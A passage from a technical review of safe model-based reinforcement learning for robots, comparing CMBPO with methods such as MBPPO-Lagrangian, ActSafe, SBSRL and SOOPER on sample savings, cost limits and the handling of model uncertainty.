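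The average scores can also hide unreliable policies. On one dataset for a two-legged walking robot, NEUBAY had the highest mean score, 106.4, but its standard deviation over six training runs was 23.0. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment, as is common in offline research. On a physical robot, those trials would carry the risks that offline training is meant to avoid.

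Longer rollouts alone would do little to improve CMBPO's cost estimates, because these give very little weight to anything more than a few steps ahead. The designer would also have to raise $\lambda$, which controls this weight.

For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties. They describe MOReL, an earlier offline method that combines a severe penalty with rollouts of up to 500 steps. When the networks disagree too much, MOReL moves the simulated agent to a final state with a large negative reward, so the policy learns to avoid uncertain situations, whereas CMBPO's cap only ends the rollout.

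## How much real experience do the two adaptations save, and at what cost in safety?

CMBPO's mixing ratio and uncertainty cap should save real experience without making the robot less safe. Three quantities describe this trade-off: the number of real samples needed to reach a given return, the total cost the robot incurs while it learns, and the cost return of the final policy. A method can do well on one and badly on another.

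Suppose a robot trained with a model-free method takes a million real steps and touches a wall on 2% of them, while one trained with a model-based method takes 100,000 steps and touches a wall on 6%. The model-based method uses a tenth of the samples and causes 6,000 contacts instead of 20,000, although its robot is three times as likely to touch a wall on any given training step. If the limit is 10 contacts per run, and the final model-based policy averages 12 while the model-free policy averages 9, only the model-free policy is safe.

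### The three tasks

Zanger and colleagues tested CMBPO in 2021 on two robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Ant has four legs and eight motorised joints. HalfCheetah has six motorised joints and runs in two dimensions. The agent sets the motor torques and observes the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and body.

| Task | Reward | When the robot incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| AntSafe | Forward speed and staying upright, minus penalties for effort and contact forces | Its torso is within 1.8 units of a wall, or it topples over |
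| HalfCheetahSafe | Forward speed, minus a penalty for effort | Its torso is within 2.0 units of an object moving ahead of it |
| AntCircle | Running along a circle | It leaves a safe corridor |

The limit of 10 applies to discounted costs. With CMBPO's discount factor of 0.97, a robot could incur a cost of 1 on 30% of its steps, spread evenly, and still count as safe.

CMBPO used an ensemble of seven networks, initial mixing ratios of 0.2 to 0.4 and initial horizons of 5 to 7 steps. Zanger and colleagues compared it with CPO and with two Lagrangian methods, PPO-L and TRPO-L, which add a penalty on cost to standard policy algorithms. They also ran TRPO without a cost constraint, and it exceeded the cost limit on all three tasks, so maximising reward alone was not enough to keep the agent safe. All four baselines learn only from real samples. The results come from four training runs with different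 random seeds for CMBPO and two for each baseline.

### Fewer samples and a lower total cost

CMBPO reached the final returns of the model-free methods on every task. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples according to the paper's abstract, and one to two orders of magnitude fewer according to the results section. The abstract's figure is more cautious, since two orders of magnitude would mean 100 times fewer.

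To measure total cost, Zanger and colleagues chose a target return for each task and added up all costs until a method produced a policy that reached the target and respected the limit. The table gives these totals in thousands.

| Task and target return | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-L | TRPO-L | Best baseline ÷ CMBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntSafe, 2,500 | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 | 21 |
| HalfCheetahSafe, 3,000 | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 | 1.7 |
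| AntCircle, 2,000 | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 | 14 |

CMBPO nevertheless kept to the limit slightly less steadily during training than the safe baselines, although its final policies were safe. Total cost can still fall because it is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{total cost}=\text{real steps}\times\text{average cost per step}.$$

A method that needs one-twentieth as many training steps as the baseline can incur up to 20 times as much safety cost per step before its total safety cost exceeds the baseline's.

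A method can lower the total cost while raising the average cost per step. The paper does not give the sample saving for each row of the table, but if CMBPO needed a tenth of CPO's real steps on HalfCheetahSafe, its average cost per step was 5.8 times CPO's, because the total fell only from 100 to 58. On AntSafe, a 20-fold saving would mean roughly the same cost per step as TRPO-L. The total is the more useful measure if every contact wears down a bumper a little. A higher risk per step is a serious drawback if one contact can break the robot, because the first collision may end the experiment long before the total matters.

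Zanger and colleagues attribute the less steady behaviour to poor advantage estimates early in training, when rollouts are short and the value networks have not yet learned much. CMBPO sometimes achieved higher final returns than the model-free methods. They suggest two explanations for this. Temporary violations may have let the robot explore more, and CMBPO's use of mean predictions may have made its gradients less noisy. If the first explanation is right, enforcing the safety constraints more strictly would remove some of this extra return.

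### Which adaptation helped?

The sample saving is measured against methods that have no dynamics model, so it reflects the combined effect of CMBPO's model and the two adaptations. To separate the adaptations, Zanger and colleagues changed one at a time on AntSafe and AntCircle, with four runs for each version. One version kept the mixing ratio fixed. Two others replaced the uncertainty cap with a schedule that lengthened all rollouts over 1,000 rounds of training, either from 3 to 15 steps or from 5 to 25. The researchers had searched for good fixed ratios and schedules beforehand, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

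With a schedule instead of the uncertainty cap, the value networks often became less accurate for a while, and sometimes never recovered. Full CMBPO reached higher returns and kept to the limit better.

The benefit of adaptive mixing was much less clear. On AntCircle, the version with a fixed ratio seemed slightly more likely to settle on a mediocre policy, but results varied so much between runs that Zanger and colleagues remained sceptical. Adaptive mixing requires more real samples per round early on, when the model is poor, which could have slowed learning, but they found that a fixed ratio gave no head start.

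The effect may be small because the cap left little for the mixing rule to correct. With CMBPO's settings, the rule has nothing to correct once rollouts average about nine or ten steps. Reporting how often the ratio was above zero would have made the experiment more informative. The fixed-ratio version learned about as quickly as full CMBPO, which suggests that most of the sample saving came from having a model at all and that the cap mainly kept training stable.

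### Few runs and a known cost function

Two runs per baseline are very few. If the results of separate runs follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for their mean extends 12.7 standard errors to either side with two runs, and 3.2 with four. The cost totals have no measure of spread. The 14-fold and 21-fold differences are probably too large to be due to chance, but the 1.7-fold difference on HalfCheetahSafe could easily be due to chance.

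CMBPO also had the advantage of a known cost formula, which a real robot might not have. In AntSafe, this meant the program could calculate the distance from any predicted position to the nearest wall. A robot that had to learn from its own collisions which situations are costly would have a further source of error, and if it behaved safely, its data would contain few costly situations.

The baselines did not include another model-based safe method, so the comparison cannot show whether CMBPO's use of uncertainty is better than other ways of handling model error. Zanger has released the code, but there seems to be no published replication.

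The tasks also suited the method because the robots observed their own state almost completely. Preliminary results were poor on Safety Gym, where the observations are less complete, but the paper gives no numbers for them.

### Safety Gym with an ensemble and short rollouts

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. In its Goal tasks, a robot must reach a series of target positions on a plane while avoiding hazards, and each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the run's cost. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and drive. Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The usual limit is a cost of 25 per run of 1,000 steps, so a robot can spend up to 2.5% of its steps inside hazards.

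Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, combined PPO-L with an ensemble of eight networks. Their method, MBPPO-Lagrangian, works in rounds:

1. The robot collects real data with its current policy, and the program trains the ensemble on these data.
2. The program generates rollouts from the starting positions of the task, and picks a network at random for each step. Rollouts last 80 steps, while a real run lasts 750.
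3. It updates the policy and the price on cost. The first update in a round uses 5% real data, and later ones use only model samples.
4. It tests the new policy in the six most accurate networks. If the return has improved in at least four of them, it generates new rollouts and continues. Otherwise the robot collects more real data.

The ensemble thus determines how long the program can train before it needs new data, whereas CMBPO uses disagreement to limit individual rollouts. The test in step 4 uses only reward. If all six networks predicted a higher return and a higher cost, training would continue, and only the penalty on cost would counteract the increase in cost.

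A short rollout can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the cost limit, because it covers only part of a full run. A policy that enters hazards 30 times in a full run, evenly spread, would do so about 3 times in 80 steps. That is well below the limit of 18 that Jayant and Bhatnagar set for a full run, even though the policy exceeds it. CMBPO uses a value network to estimate the costs after the rollout ends, while Jayant and Bhatnagar multiplied the limit by a factor $\beta$.

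Setting $\beta$ to the share of the run that a rollout covers, $80/750\approx0.11$, limits a rollout's cost to 1.9. This still led to violations in the real environment, which Jayant and Bhatnagar attribute to errors in the model. They settled on $\beta=0.02$, which limits a rollout's cost to 0.36, or 3.4 per full run if discounting is ignored. Training therefore had to hold the program to about a fifth of the permitted cost in the model to keep it within the limit in the real environment. A smaller $\beta$ lowered both cost and reward.

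This margin is a rough measure of how much caution the model's errors required on these tasks. CMBPO's mixing ratio and rollout lengths adapt as the model improves, but $\beta$ stays fixed. The designer also has to find $\beta$ by training with several values and measuring real costs, and on a physical robot those trials would also cause violations.

### What the method saved on Safety Gym

Jayant and Bhatnagar ran each algorithm eight times on PointGoal and CarGoal. MBPPO-Lagrangian reached PPO-L's final return after 450,000 real steps, while PPO-L needed about 2 million. Overall, they report that MBPPO-Lagrangian needed three to four times fewer samples and had about 60% fewer total violations. Its final policies stayed within the limit.

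Violations fell by a factor of 2.5 and samples by a factor of 3 to 4 so, by the same calculation as for CMBPO, the robot entered hazards 1.2 to 1.6 times as often per step during training. Safe-LOOP, a model-based method that plans actions online, had a similar total number of violations but lower returns.

Saving samples took far more computation. Training for 450,000 steps took about 6 hours, while PPO-L finished all its training in 14 minutes, partly because it collected simulated experience on eight processors at once. In a simulator, the saving isn't worth the extra computation. But on a robot that acts 20 times a second, the 1.55 million steps saved would take about 22 hours, and someone would have to supervise them.

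Jayant and Bhatnagar used a modified state description that makes the dynamics easier to learn, as earlier model-based methods had done. They therefore did not solve the difficulties that CMBPO had with Safety Gym's original observations. Their released code also removes the vases, which are movable obstacles, and shortens the runs from 1,000 to 750 steps, but it raises the number of hazards from 10 to 15, which makes the tasks harder. The saving therefore cannot be compared directly with CMBPO's, which was measured with different robots, limits and baselines.

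The method failed on DoggoGoal. Its final policy had an average return of −0.69, compared with 1.63 for PPO-L and 21.3 for PPO without a cost limit. Safe-LOOP, at −0.14, also did worse than PPO-L. Jayant and Bhatnagar suggest that a cautious agent sees too little of its environment to learn a good model. On PointGoal, they found that the model's error on held-out data fell more slowly when the agent had a cost limit than when it explored freely. A cost limit can thus make the model less accurate, which in turn makes the limit harder to respect.

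### Newer comparisons

There is little direct evidence of how CMBPO compares with current methods. Many newer experiments use Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a broader benchmark. *CSPO* (2026) tests a new algorithm against 11 others on nine of the benchmark's tasks, but none of the 11 uses a learned dynamics model. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) lists eight earlier algorithms, including MBPPO-Lagrangian but not CMBPO.

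SafeDreamer learns to predict a compressed representation of what the robot observes, so it can also work from camera images. It achieved nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One version simulates many action sequences before each real step and gives priority to those whose predicted cost is under the limit. It estimates the cost of a full run by multiplying the average cost per step in a short sequence by the length of the run. Jayant and Bhatnagar found this proportional rule too lenient, but an optimistic estimate may do less harm in SafeDreamer because it replans after every step and can react to what the robot has just observed.

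An agent can keep its safety cost low without learning the task. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compared SafeDreamer with model-free methods that had up to 5 million steps. On AntGoal and DoggoGoal, where four-legged robots must reach targets, the model-free methods learned while SafeDreamer stagnated. This fits the earlier failure on DoggoGoal, although CMBPO's results on AntSafe show that a learned model can work for a four-legged robot. The same comparison found that PPO-L did worse on both reward and safety with a stricter cost limit of 2 than with a limit of 25.

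*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) introduced CERL and tested it on Safety Gym with the usual cost limit of 25. CERL was the only algorithm compared that stayed safe throughout training, and it needed fewer samples than CPO, but its caution lowered performance. *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters* reports that constrained model-based policies often break strict safety requirements while they learn.

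A fair total should also include the data collected before policy training starts. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) proposes ITES, a method for long navigation and manipulation tasks. ITES begins with 30,000 random steps to train its models. It met its safety budget consistently across seeds, but random actions do not avoid obstacles, so a physical robot could do much of its damage in this phase. CMBPO also needs a small set of data from an untrained policy to set its uncertainty limits.

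Costs during training also do not reliably predict the safety of the final policy. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added signals from a model that interprets images to PPO-L and trained a simulated car for 2 million steps. In the last round of training, the average cost was 25.6 with the added signals and 43.0 without them, against a limit of 25. The researchers then tested the trained policies over 200 runs and detected no difference in how often catastrophes occurred. The policies chose actions partly at random during training but not in the tests, so the training and test results reflect different behaviour. CMBPO also trains a policy that acts partly at random, so a designer who plans to switch off that randomness on the finished robot would need to measure the policy's cost return again.

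## How do other safe policy methods allow for model error?

CMBPO limits the average model error in its training data, but then uses the predicted cost return without adjusting it for the remaining error. Other methods keep uncertain predictions but treat them pessimistically, assuming a higher cost for a policy the more uncertain the model is about it.

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and four plausible dynamics models predict cost returns of 7, 8, 9 and 12 for a new policy. The average is 9, so a rule based on the average accepts the policy. A joint constraint requires every model's prediction to stay within the limit, so it rejects the policy because one model predicts 12. A third rule adds a multiple of the models' standard deviation, about 1.9, to the average. It rejects the policy if the multiple is above 0.53. CMBPO is closest to the first rule, since it picks a network at random for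 each step of a rollout.

The joint constraint rejects a safe policy if one of the first three models is right. It accepts an unsafe policy only if every model underestimates the cost return, for example if they predict 7, 8, 9 and 9.5 when the true value is 12.

### Adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

The simplest way to be pessimistic is to charge for uncertainty at every step of a rollout:

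$$\tilde J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]\le d .$$

The vector $\sigma(s,a)$ contains the model's epistemic standard deviation for each state dimension, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this uncertainty is penalised. With $\lambda=2$, a slow step with an uncertainty of 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.02, while a fast turn with an uncertainty of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1, the same as for touching a wall.

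In 2021, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues proposed Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), which adjusts this price using the costs that the agent actually incurs:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The update has the same form as in Lagrangian methods, but $\lambda$ multiplies uncertainty instead of cost. With $\eta=0.1$ and a limit of 10, an observed cost return of 15 raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.5, and a later cost return of 4 lowers it to 0.9. A policy that meets the limit with the penalty included is also safe in the environment, provided that the penalty covers the effect of the model's errors. The adjustment cannot ensure in advance that the penalty is large enough, because it raises $\lambda$ only after a violation.

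Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, derive a value of $\lambda$ that is always high enough under their assumptions:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt n)\,\beta}{\sigma_w}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of state dimensions and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. $\beta$ is large enough that the true dynamics lie within $\beta$ model standard deviations of the model's prediction everywhere. $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost of one step. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one wrong prediction can change the cost of every later step. Dividing by the noise makes sense because a prediction error much smaller than the noise hardly changes the distribution of next states.

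This value of $\lambda$ is far too cautious to use. For a robot with seven state dimensions, $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.97$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, it is about 2,360, so an uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add 79 to the predicted cost return. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of penalty with image-based models but chooses $\lambda$ by experiment. A penalty set this way makes the policy more cautious but doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

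### Failures within a fixed horizon

A limit on average cost is a poor description of some dangers, such as a fall that ends the run. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, let the designer list unsafe states that the robot should never enter. Other states are irrecoverable, meaning that they are not yet failures but lead to one whatever the robot does. For example, a car is in an irrecoverable state if it is 10 metres from a pedestrian and needs 20 metres to stop. The central assumption is that failure follows within $H^*$ steps of entering any irrecoverable state, so an agent that looks far enough ahead can avoid the danger. For a car, the time it takes to stop from top speed gives a value for $H^*$.

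Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), changes the reward. A simulated robot that fails stays in the failed state and receives $-C$ at every later step. The penalty has to satisfy

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. The condition comes from comparing an unsafe action with a safe one. After an unsafe action, the robot can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then receives $-C$ forever:

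$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*})-C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe and earn at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The condition on $C$ keeps the value of an unsafe action below this, so the best policy never chooses one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must be above 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, and above 1.73 if it can take 100, because discounting reduces the weight of a later penalty.

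With a learned model, the guarantee needs two more conditions. The real dynamics must be deterministic, and the model must be calibrated, which means that it predicts a set of possible next states $\hat T(s,a)$ that always includes the true one. The program then values each action by the worst state in that set:

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\ \max_{a'}\ \underline Q(s',a').$$

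The changed reward is $\tilde r$. If at least one action in a state has a worst-case value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold, and then the theorem does not guarantee safety.

Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random dynamics. They call an action irrecoverable if it leads to failure with probability at least $p$, whatever the robot does next, and assume that failure then comes within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their derivation divides by $q\gamma^H-p$ as if it were positive. But they also note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, which makes $q\gamma^H-p$ negative, so the resulting condition does not establish safety.

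The practical algorithm trains on the average over the ensemble's predictions rather than the worst case, because taking the minimum seemed too cautious and hindered exploration. Its rollouts have a fixed length of 10 steps, and 10% of each training batch is real data. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots, each of which had to move forward without falling or, in one case, without its head touching the ground. It achieved similar or higher returns than four model-free safe methods with a fraction of their violations. MBPO, which is the same algorithm with $C=0$, needed about as few samples but had more violations, so the penalty itself made training safer. When the researchers set $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning.

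### Exploring inside a safe set

Pessimism can keep an agent from collecting the data that would improve its model. A robot that has only walked slowly may never find out that moderately fast turns are safe.

ActSafe addresses this by being pessimistic about safety and optimistic about what it can learn. It chooses the most informative policy among those it can already certify as safe. The theoretical version has four steps:

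1. From all the data so far, the program builds a set $\mathcal M_n$ of dynamics that are still plausible.
2. It calculates the highest cost return that each policy could have under any of them, $P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,f)$.
3. From the safe set, it picks the policy whose trajectory could pass through the most uncertain states, using the most optimistic plausible dynamics for this estimate.
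4. The robot runs that policy, and the program updates the model and the safe set.

The safe set starts with policies that the designer already knows to be safe. A new policy $\pi$ joins if some member $\pi'$ is similar enough to it:

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d .$$

The distance $D$ bounds how much the different actions could add to the cost return, both directly and by leading to different states. If $\pi'$ has a worst-case cost of 7 and the limit is 10, policies at a distance of up to 3 can join the safe set. If new data lower the worst case to 5, policies at a distance of up to 5 can join. After a fixed number of runs, ActSafe stops choosing policies for the information they would provide and maximises reward within the safe set.

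The guarantee assumes that the dynamics and the cost change smoothly, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the true dynamics belong to the class of functions that a chosen Gaussian process kernel can represent, with a known bound on their complexity. Under these assumptions, every run is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. After $n^*$ runs, the policy's return is also within $\epsilon$ of the best return in the reachable safe set, which contains the policies that a chain of safe steps can connect to the starting ones. The method may not find a better safe policy outside this set.

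According to As and colleagues, this is the first such combination of safety and a limited number of runs for continuous states and actions. However, the number of runs is too large to be practical, because it grows at least with the sixth power of the run length. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the number by at least 64, and for runs of 1,000 steps, the sixth-power factor alone is $10^{18}$.

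The first experiments with ActSafe stay close to the theory, using Gaussian process models of a pendulum and of a pole on a moving cart. In ten runs of exploration, ActSafe incurred no safety cost. A version without pessimism, which used only the mean prediction, violated the safety limits, as did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. However, both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe.

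The version for camera images replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of networks and the worst case with the uncertainty penalty. It also uses the log-barrier solver from CERL, which keeps the policy away from the limit during optimisation. As and colleagues tested it on three Safety Gym tasks with the usual cost limit. It had far fewer violations than LAMBDA (an earlier model-based method), CPO and a version of SafeDreamer, but slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

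All these methods first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for danger, because an untrained network cannot identify safe policies. That is under 5% of the training data, but it amounts to 200 full runs. If the robot spent 5% of those steps inside hazards, that would be 10,000 unsafe steps before the safety comparison began. As and colleagues suggest that this phase could take place under supervision. They also tried replacing it with 300,000 steps in a simulator, then changed the robot's motor strength or damping. ActSafe adapted safely to the new dynamics, but versions without pessimism did not always.

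### One constraint for each sampled model

ActSafe's worst case $P_n$ is hard to compute because it ranges over infinitely many dynamics, so the practical version replaces it with the penalty and loses the guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with a finite set of sampled dynamics, as in the example with four models. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ complete dynamics functions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ from a Gaussian process before training starts. As data arrive, it clips each function to the range that the data still allow. Before every run, it solves

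$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\ \text{ for all } m,\qquad J_\sigma(\pi,\mu)\ge d_\sigma .$$

The program estimates reward with the mean prediction $\mu$ but checks the cost under every sampled function. With a margin $\Delta$ of 1.5 and a limit of 10, all predicted cost returns must be 8.5 or less. The policy with predictions of 7, 8, 9 and 12 would still fail if the fourth prediction dropped to 8, because the third is above 8.5.

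The last constraint requires the total uncertainty along the trajectory, $J_\sigma$, to be at least a set minimum, so that the run is informative enough to justify the time it takes. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this minimum, the constraint has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet it, the model is accurate for all of them, and the program stops exploring. ActSafe, by contrast, ignores reward in its first phase.

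The safety proof needs only one of the sampled functions to be close to the truth. Suppose one differs from the true dynamics $f^*$ by at most $\zeta$ in each state dimension, everywhere. With Gaussian noise, an error of this size can change the expected cost of the remaining steps by at most $TC_{\max}\sqrt n\,\zeta/\sigma_w$, where $T$ is the length of a run and $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step. The error can occur at each of the $T$ steps, so

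$$|J_c(\pi,f^m)-J_c(\pi,f^*)|\le\frac{\sqrt n\,T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}\,\zeta=\Delta .$$

A policy with a predicted cost return of at most $d-\Delta$ under that function therefore has a true cost return of at most $d$. It is unknown which function is close, so the program applies the constraint to all of them.

How many functions are enough depends on the chance that a random one is close:

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

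The constant $B$ bounds the complexity of the difference between the true dynamics and the initial guess, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required accuracy increases. With four state dimensions, $B=1$, $\phi(\zeta)=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the program would need about 66,000 functions. In practice $\phi(\zeta)$ would be much larger, because for runs of 100 steps with $C_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, a margin of 1 requires $\zeta$ to be 0.000005.

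The designer must also know at least one policy that stays within the limit by some margin under all dynamics that are plausible at the start. If these conditions hold, every run's policy is safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$. As in CMBPO, "safe" refers to the expected cost.

The experiments used 30 sampled models with Gaussian processes. On the pendulum and the cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every run and came close to the best possible reward. When the researchers applied the constraint only to the mean prediction, the robot exceeded the limit on both tasks. SBSRL learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe did with three or five runs of pure exploration.

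These results support checking several models, but they do not test the theorem directly, because the main experiments drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following one function throughout. A separate comparison of these two methods found no violations with either. Redrawing complete functions after each run led to violations on the cart task, which exceeded the limit of 1.5 by an average of at most about 0.006.

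For more complex robots, SBSRL uses an ensemble of five neural networks and learns a separate estimate of future cost for each. The theorem does not apply to this version because the five networks can share an error, so they may all be far from the truth. CMBPO's seven networks could support a similar check.

The five-network version nevertheless did well on five simulated tasks, including some with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Before acting, it trained on a fixed dataset from another, possibly unsafe policy. In five training runs from each of five starting models, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout. MBPO, which had no safety constraint, exceeded the limit on some tasks.

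The researchers also tested this version on a fast remote-controlled car that had to drive around an obstacle made of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second. Because its measurements and motors both had delays, each observation included the five most recent measurements. Cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. SBSRL started from 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving, recorded under a safe but slow policy. Over 75 further runs, it earned more reward than that policy and kept the average cost within the limit. A version that used only the ensemble's average estimate had higher costs during training. The experiment used three random seeds, so it could easily have missed rare serious collisions.

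### Falling back on a cautious policy

ActSafe and SBSRL decide before a run whether a policy is safe. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keeps checking during the run and has a second policy ready. This prior policy $\hat\pi$ is cautious and known to be safe, for example because it comes from a simulator with a large safety margin. Before each action, the program adds up the discounted cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come:

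$$\Phi_t=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^kc_k+\gamma^t\,Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t).$$

$Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$ is the predicted cost, including the penalty for uncertainty, of taking the proposed action once and following the prior policy afterwards. If $\Phi_t$ is below the limit, the robot takes the proposed action; otherwise it takes the prior policy's action. The check tests whether the cautious prior policy could still keep the run within the limit after the new action, which is less demanding than certifying the whole new policy. Filters that override single actions work in a similar way.

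Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has incurred a discounted cost of 6 when it approaches a corner. The pessimistic estimate of the additional discounted cost of a fast turn followed by cautious walking is 4.5. The total of 10.5 is over the limit, so the prior policy takes the corner slowly. Once the model has learned more about such turns, the estimate might fall to 3.5, and the robot could try the fast turn.

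During training in the model, a rollout ends as soon as the check would call the prior policy. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from that point. If the prior would earn 20 and a safe faster route would earn 35, training favours the faster route. Higher uncertainty raises $Q_c^{\hat\pi}$ and ends rollouts sooner, so this method also sets rollout length by uncertainty. CMBPO's cap only removes later samples from the data, while a stop in SOOPER also gives the agent this reward estimate. This setup removes the constraint from the training problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

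A bonus for uncertainty in the reward encourages exploration from the start, without ActSafe's separate first phase. This allows a guarantee about performance during training as well as at the end. Wendl and colleagues prove that, over $N$ runs, the total shortfall in return relative to the best safe policy grows roughly with $\sqrt N$. With 100 times as many runs, the average shortfall per run would be about a tenth as large. The bound also contains a factor for the difficulty of learning the dynamics, which grows with $N$ and slows this improvement.

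Each run is also safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, under assumptions similar to ActSafe's. The assumption about the prior policy is demanding: its expected future cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy from every state, including any that the new policy reaches but the prior would never have visited. A prior that keeps the robot safely in the middle of a corridor may be unable to recover from a fast slide towards the wall, in which case it would take over too late.

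Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulations with altered dynamics, then continued training under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and of the methods that did so, none improved on the prior more than SOOPER did. It also worked with a prior trained only on 2 million recorded transitions from a Safety Gym task, and with camera images on the cart task. In an experiment with five random seeds on a real remote-controlled car, with three tyre obstacles and a prior from a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within the limit throughout training.

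*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* avoids relying solely on the model by switching between planning with it and taking actions directly from a learned policy. It also adapts its safety threshold as the agent improves. Unlike SOOPER's prior, the policy is learned during training, so its safety is not established in advance.

### The price of caution

A joint constraint becomes stricter with every model added. Suppose a policy is safe, but each sampled model has an independent 10% chance of predicting a cost above the limit. The chance that every model predicts a cost within the limit is 59% with five models and only 4% with 30. In practice the errors are not independent, and the models' predictions become more similar as data accumulate. A test of SBSRL on the cart task showed an effect in the same direction, as larger ensembles kept the cost further below the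 limit and earned slightly less reward. Five networks were enough for safety on this task.

Caution does not always slow learning. On a version of the cart task that gives reward only when the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre, ActSafe learned to balance the pole after 1 million steps of exploration. OPAX failed after 1 million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, the safety limit kept ActSafe in a smaller region, which happened to contain the reward. If the reward had been on the far side of a risky region, the limit would probably have slowed learning.

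The more general drawback is the need for prior knowledge. SBSRL and SOOPER need a dataset, simulator or policy good enough to make the first run safe, and ActSafe's network version needs its unprotected warm-up. CMBPO also starts with data from an untrained policy, but it doesn't need a policy that is already safe. SOOPER's requirement may be easy to meet for a robot that already has a slow, reliable controller. For a new robot without one, someone would first have to build the controller and check that it can recover from situations it does not normally enter.

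The results for ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER come from one research group at ETH Zurich, and Yarden As is an author of all three papers, so the comparisons between these methods are not independent. The experiments also do not include CMBPO. The most consistent finding is that using only the mean prediction led to more violations than taking uncertainty into account, both in simulation and on the real car.

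*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that cautious planning still needed truncated rollouts. A pessimistic rule measures uncertainty only at the states a rollout visits, and earlier errors may already have made those states unrealistic.

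## Can a safety filter keep the agent where its model is reliable?

CMBPO's mixing ratio and uncertainty cap control which simulated data train the policy, but not what the robot does in the real environment. The policy's network produces an action in every state, even those where it had no reliable training data. If the program discards every simulated fast turn, the policy learns nothing about fast turns, but its exploration noise can still cause one next to a wall. A safety filter checks each action just before the robot takes it and replaces it if necessary.

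A filter can also reject actions whose outcome the model cannot predict well. The robot then stays where both the model and the filter's own predictions are reliable. But this only works if the model is already reliable somewhere, so all these methods need data, a controller or a partial model to start from.

### Safe states and viable states

A filter that only looked one step ahead would often act too late, because the robot may already be in what Thomas and colleagues call an irrecoverable state. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, define the opposite, a viable state, as one from which some policy can very probably avoid failure:

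$$\mathcal S_V=\big\{s:\ \text{some policy } \pi \text{ satisfies } \Pr_\pi[\,s_0,\dots,s_T \text{ are all safe}\mid s_0=s\,]\ge 1-\delta\big\}.$$

The horizon $T$ has to be finite because random disturbances can be arbitrarily large. If even the best policy has a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, it has a 90% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing, but it will almost certainly fail within 10,000.

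Viability is harder to determine than failure because it depends on the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues' method uses a penalty to teach the policy to avoid irrecoverable states, whereas a filter overrides the policy.

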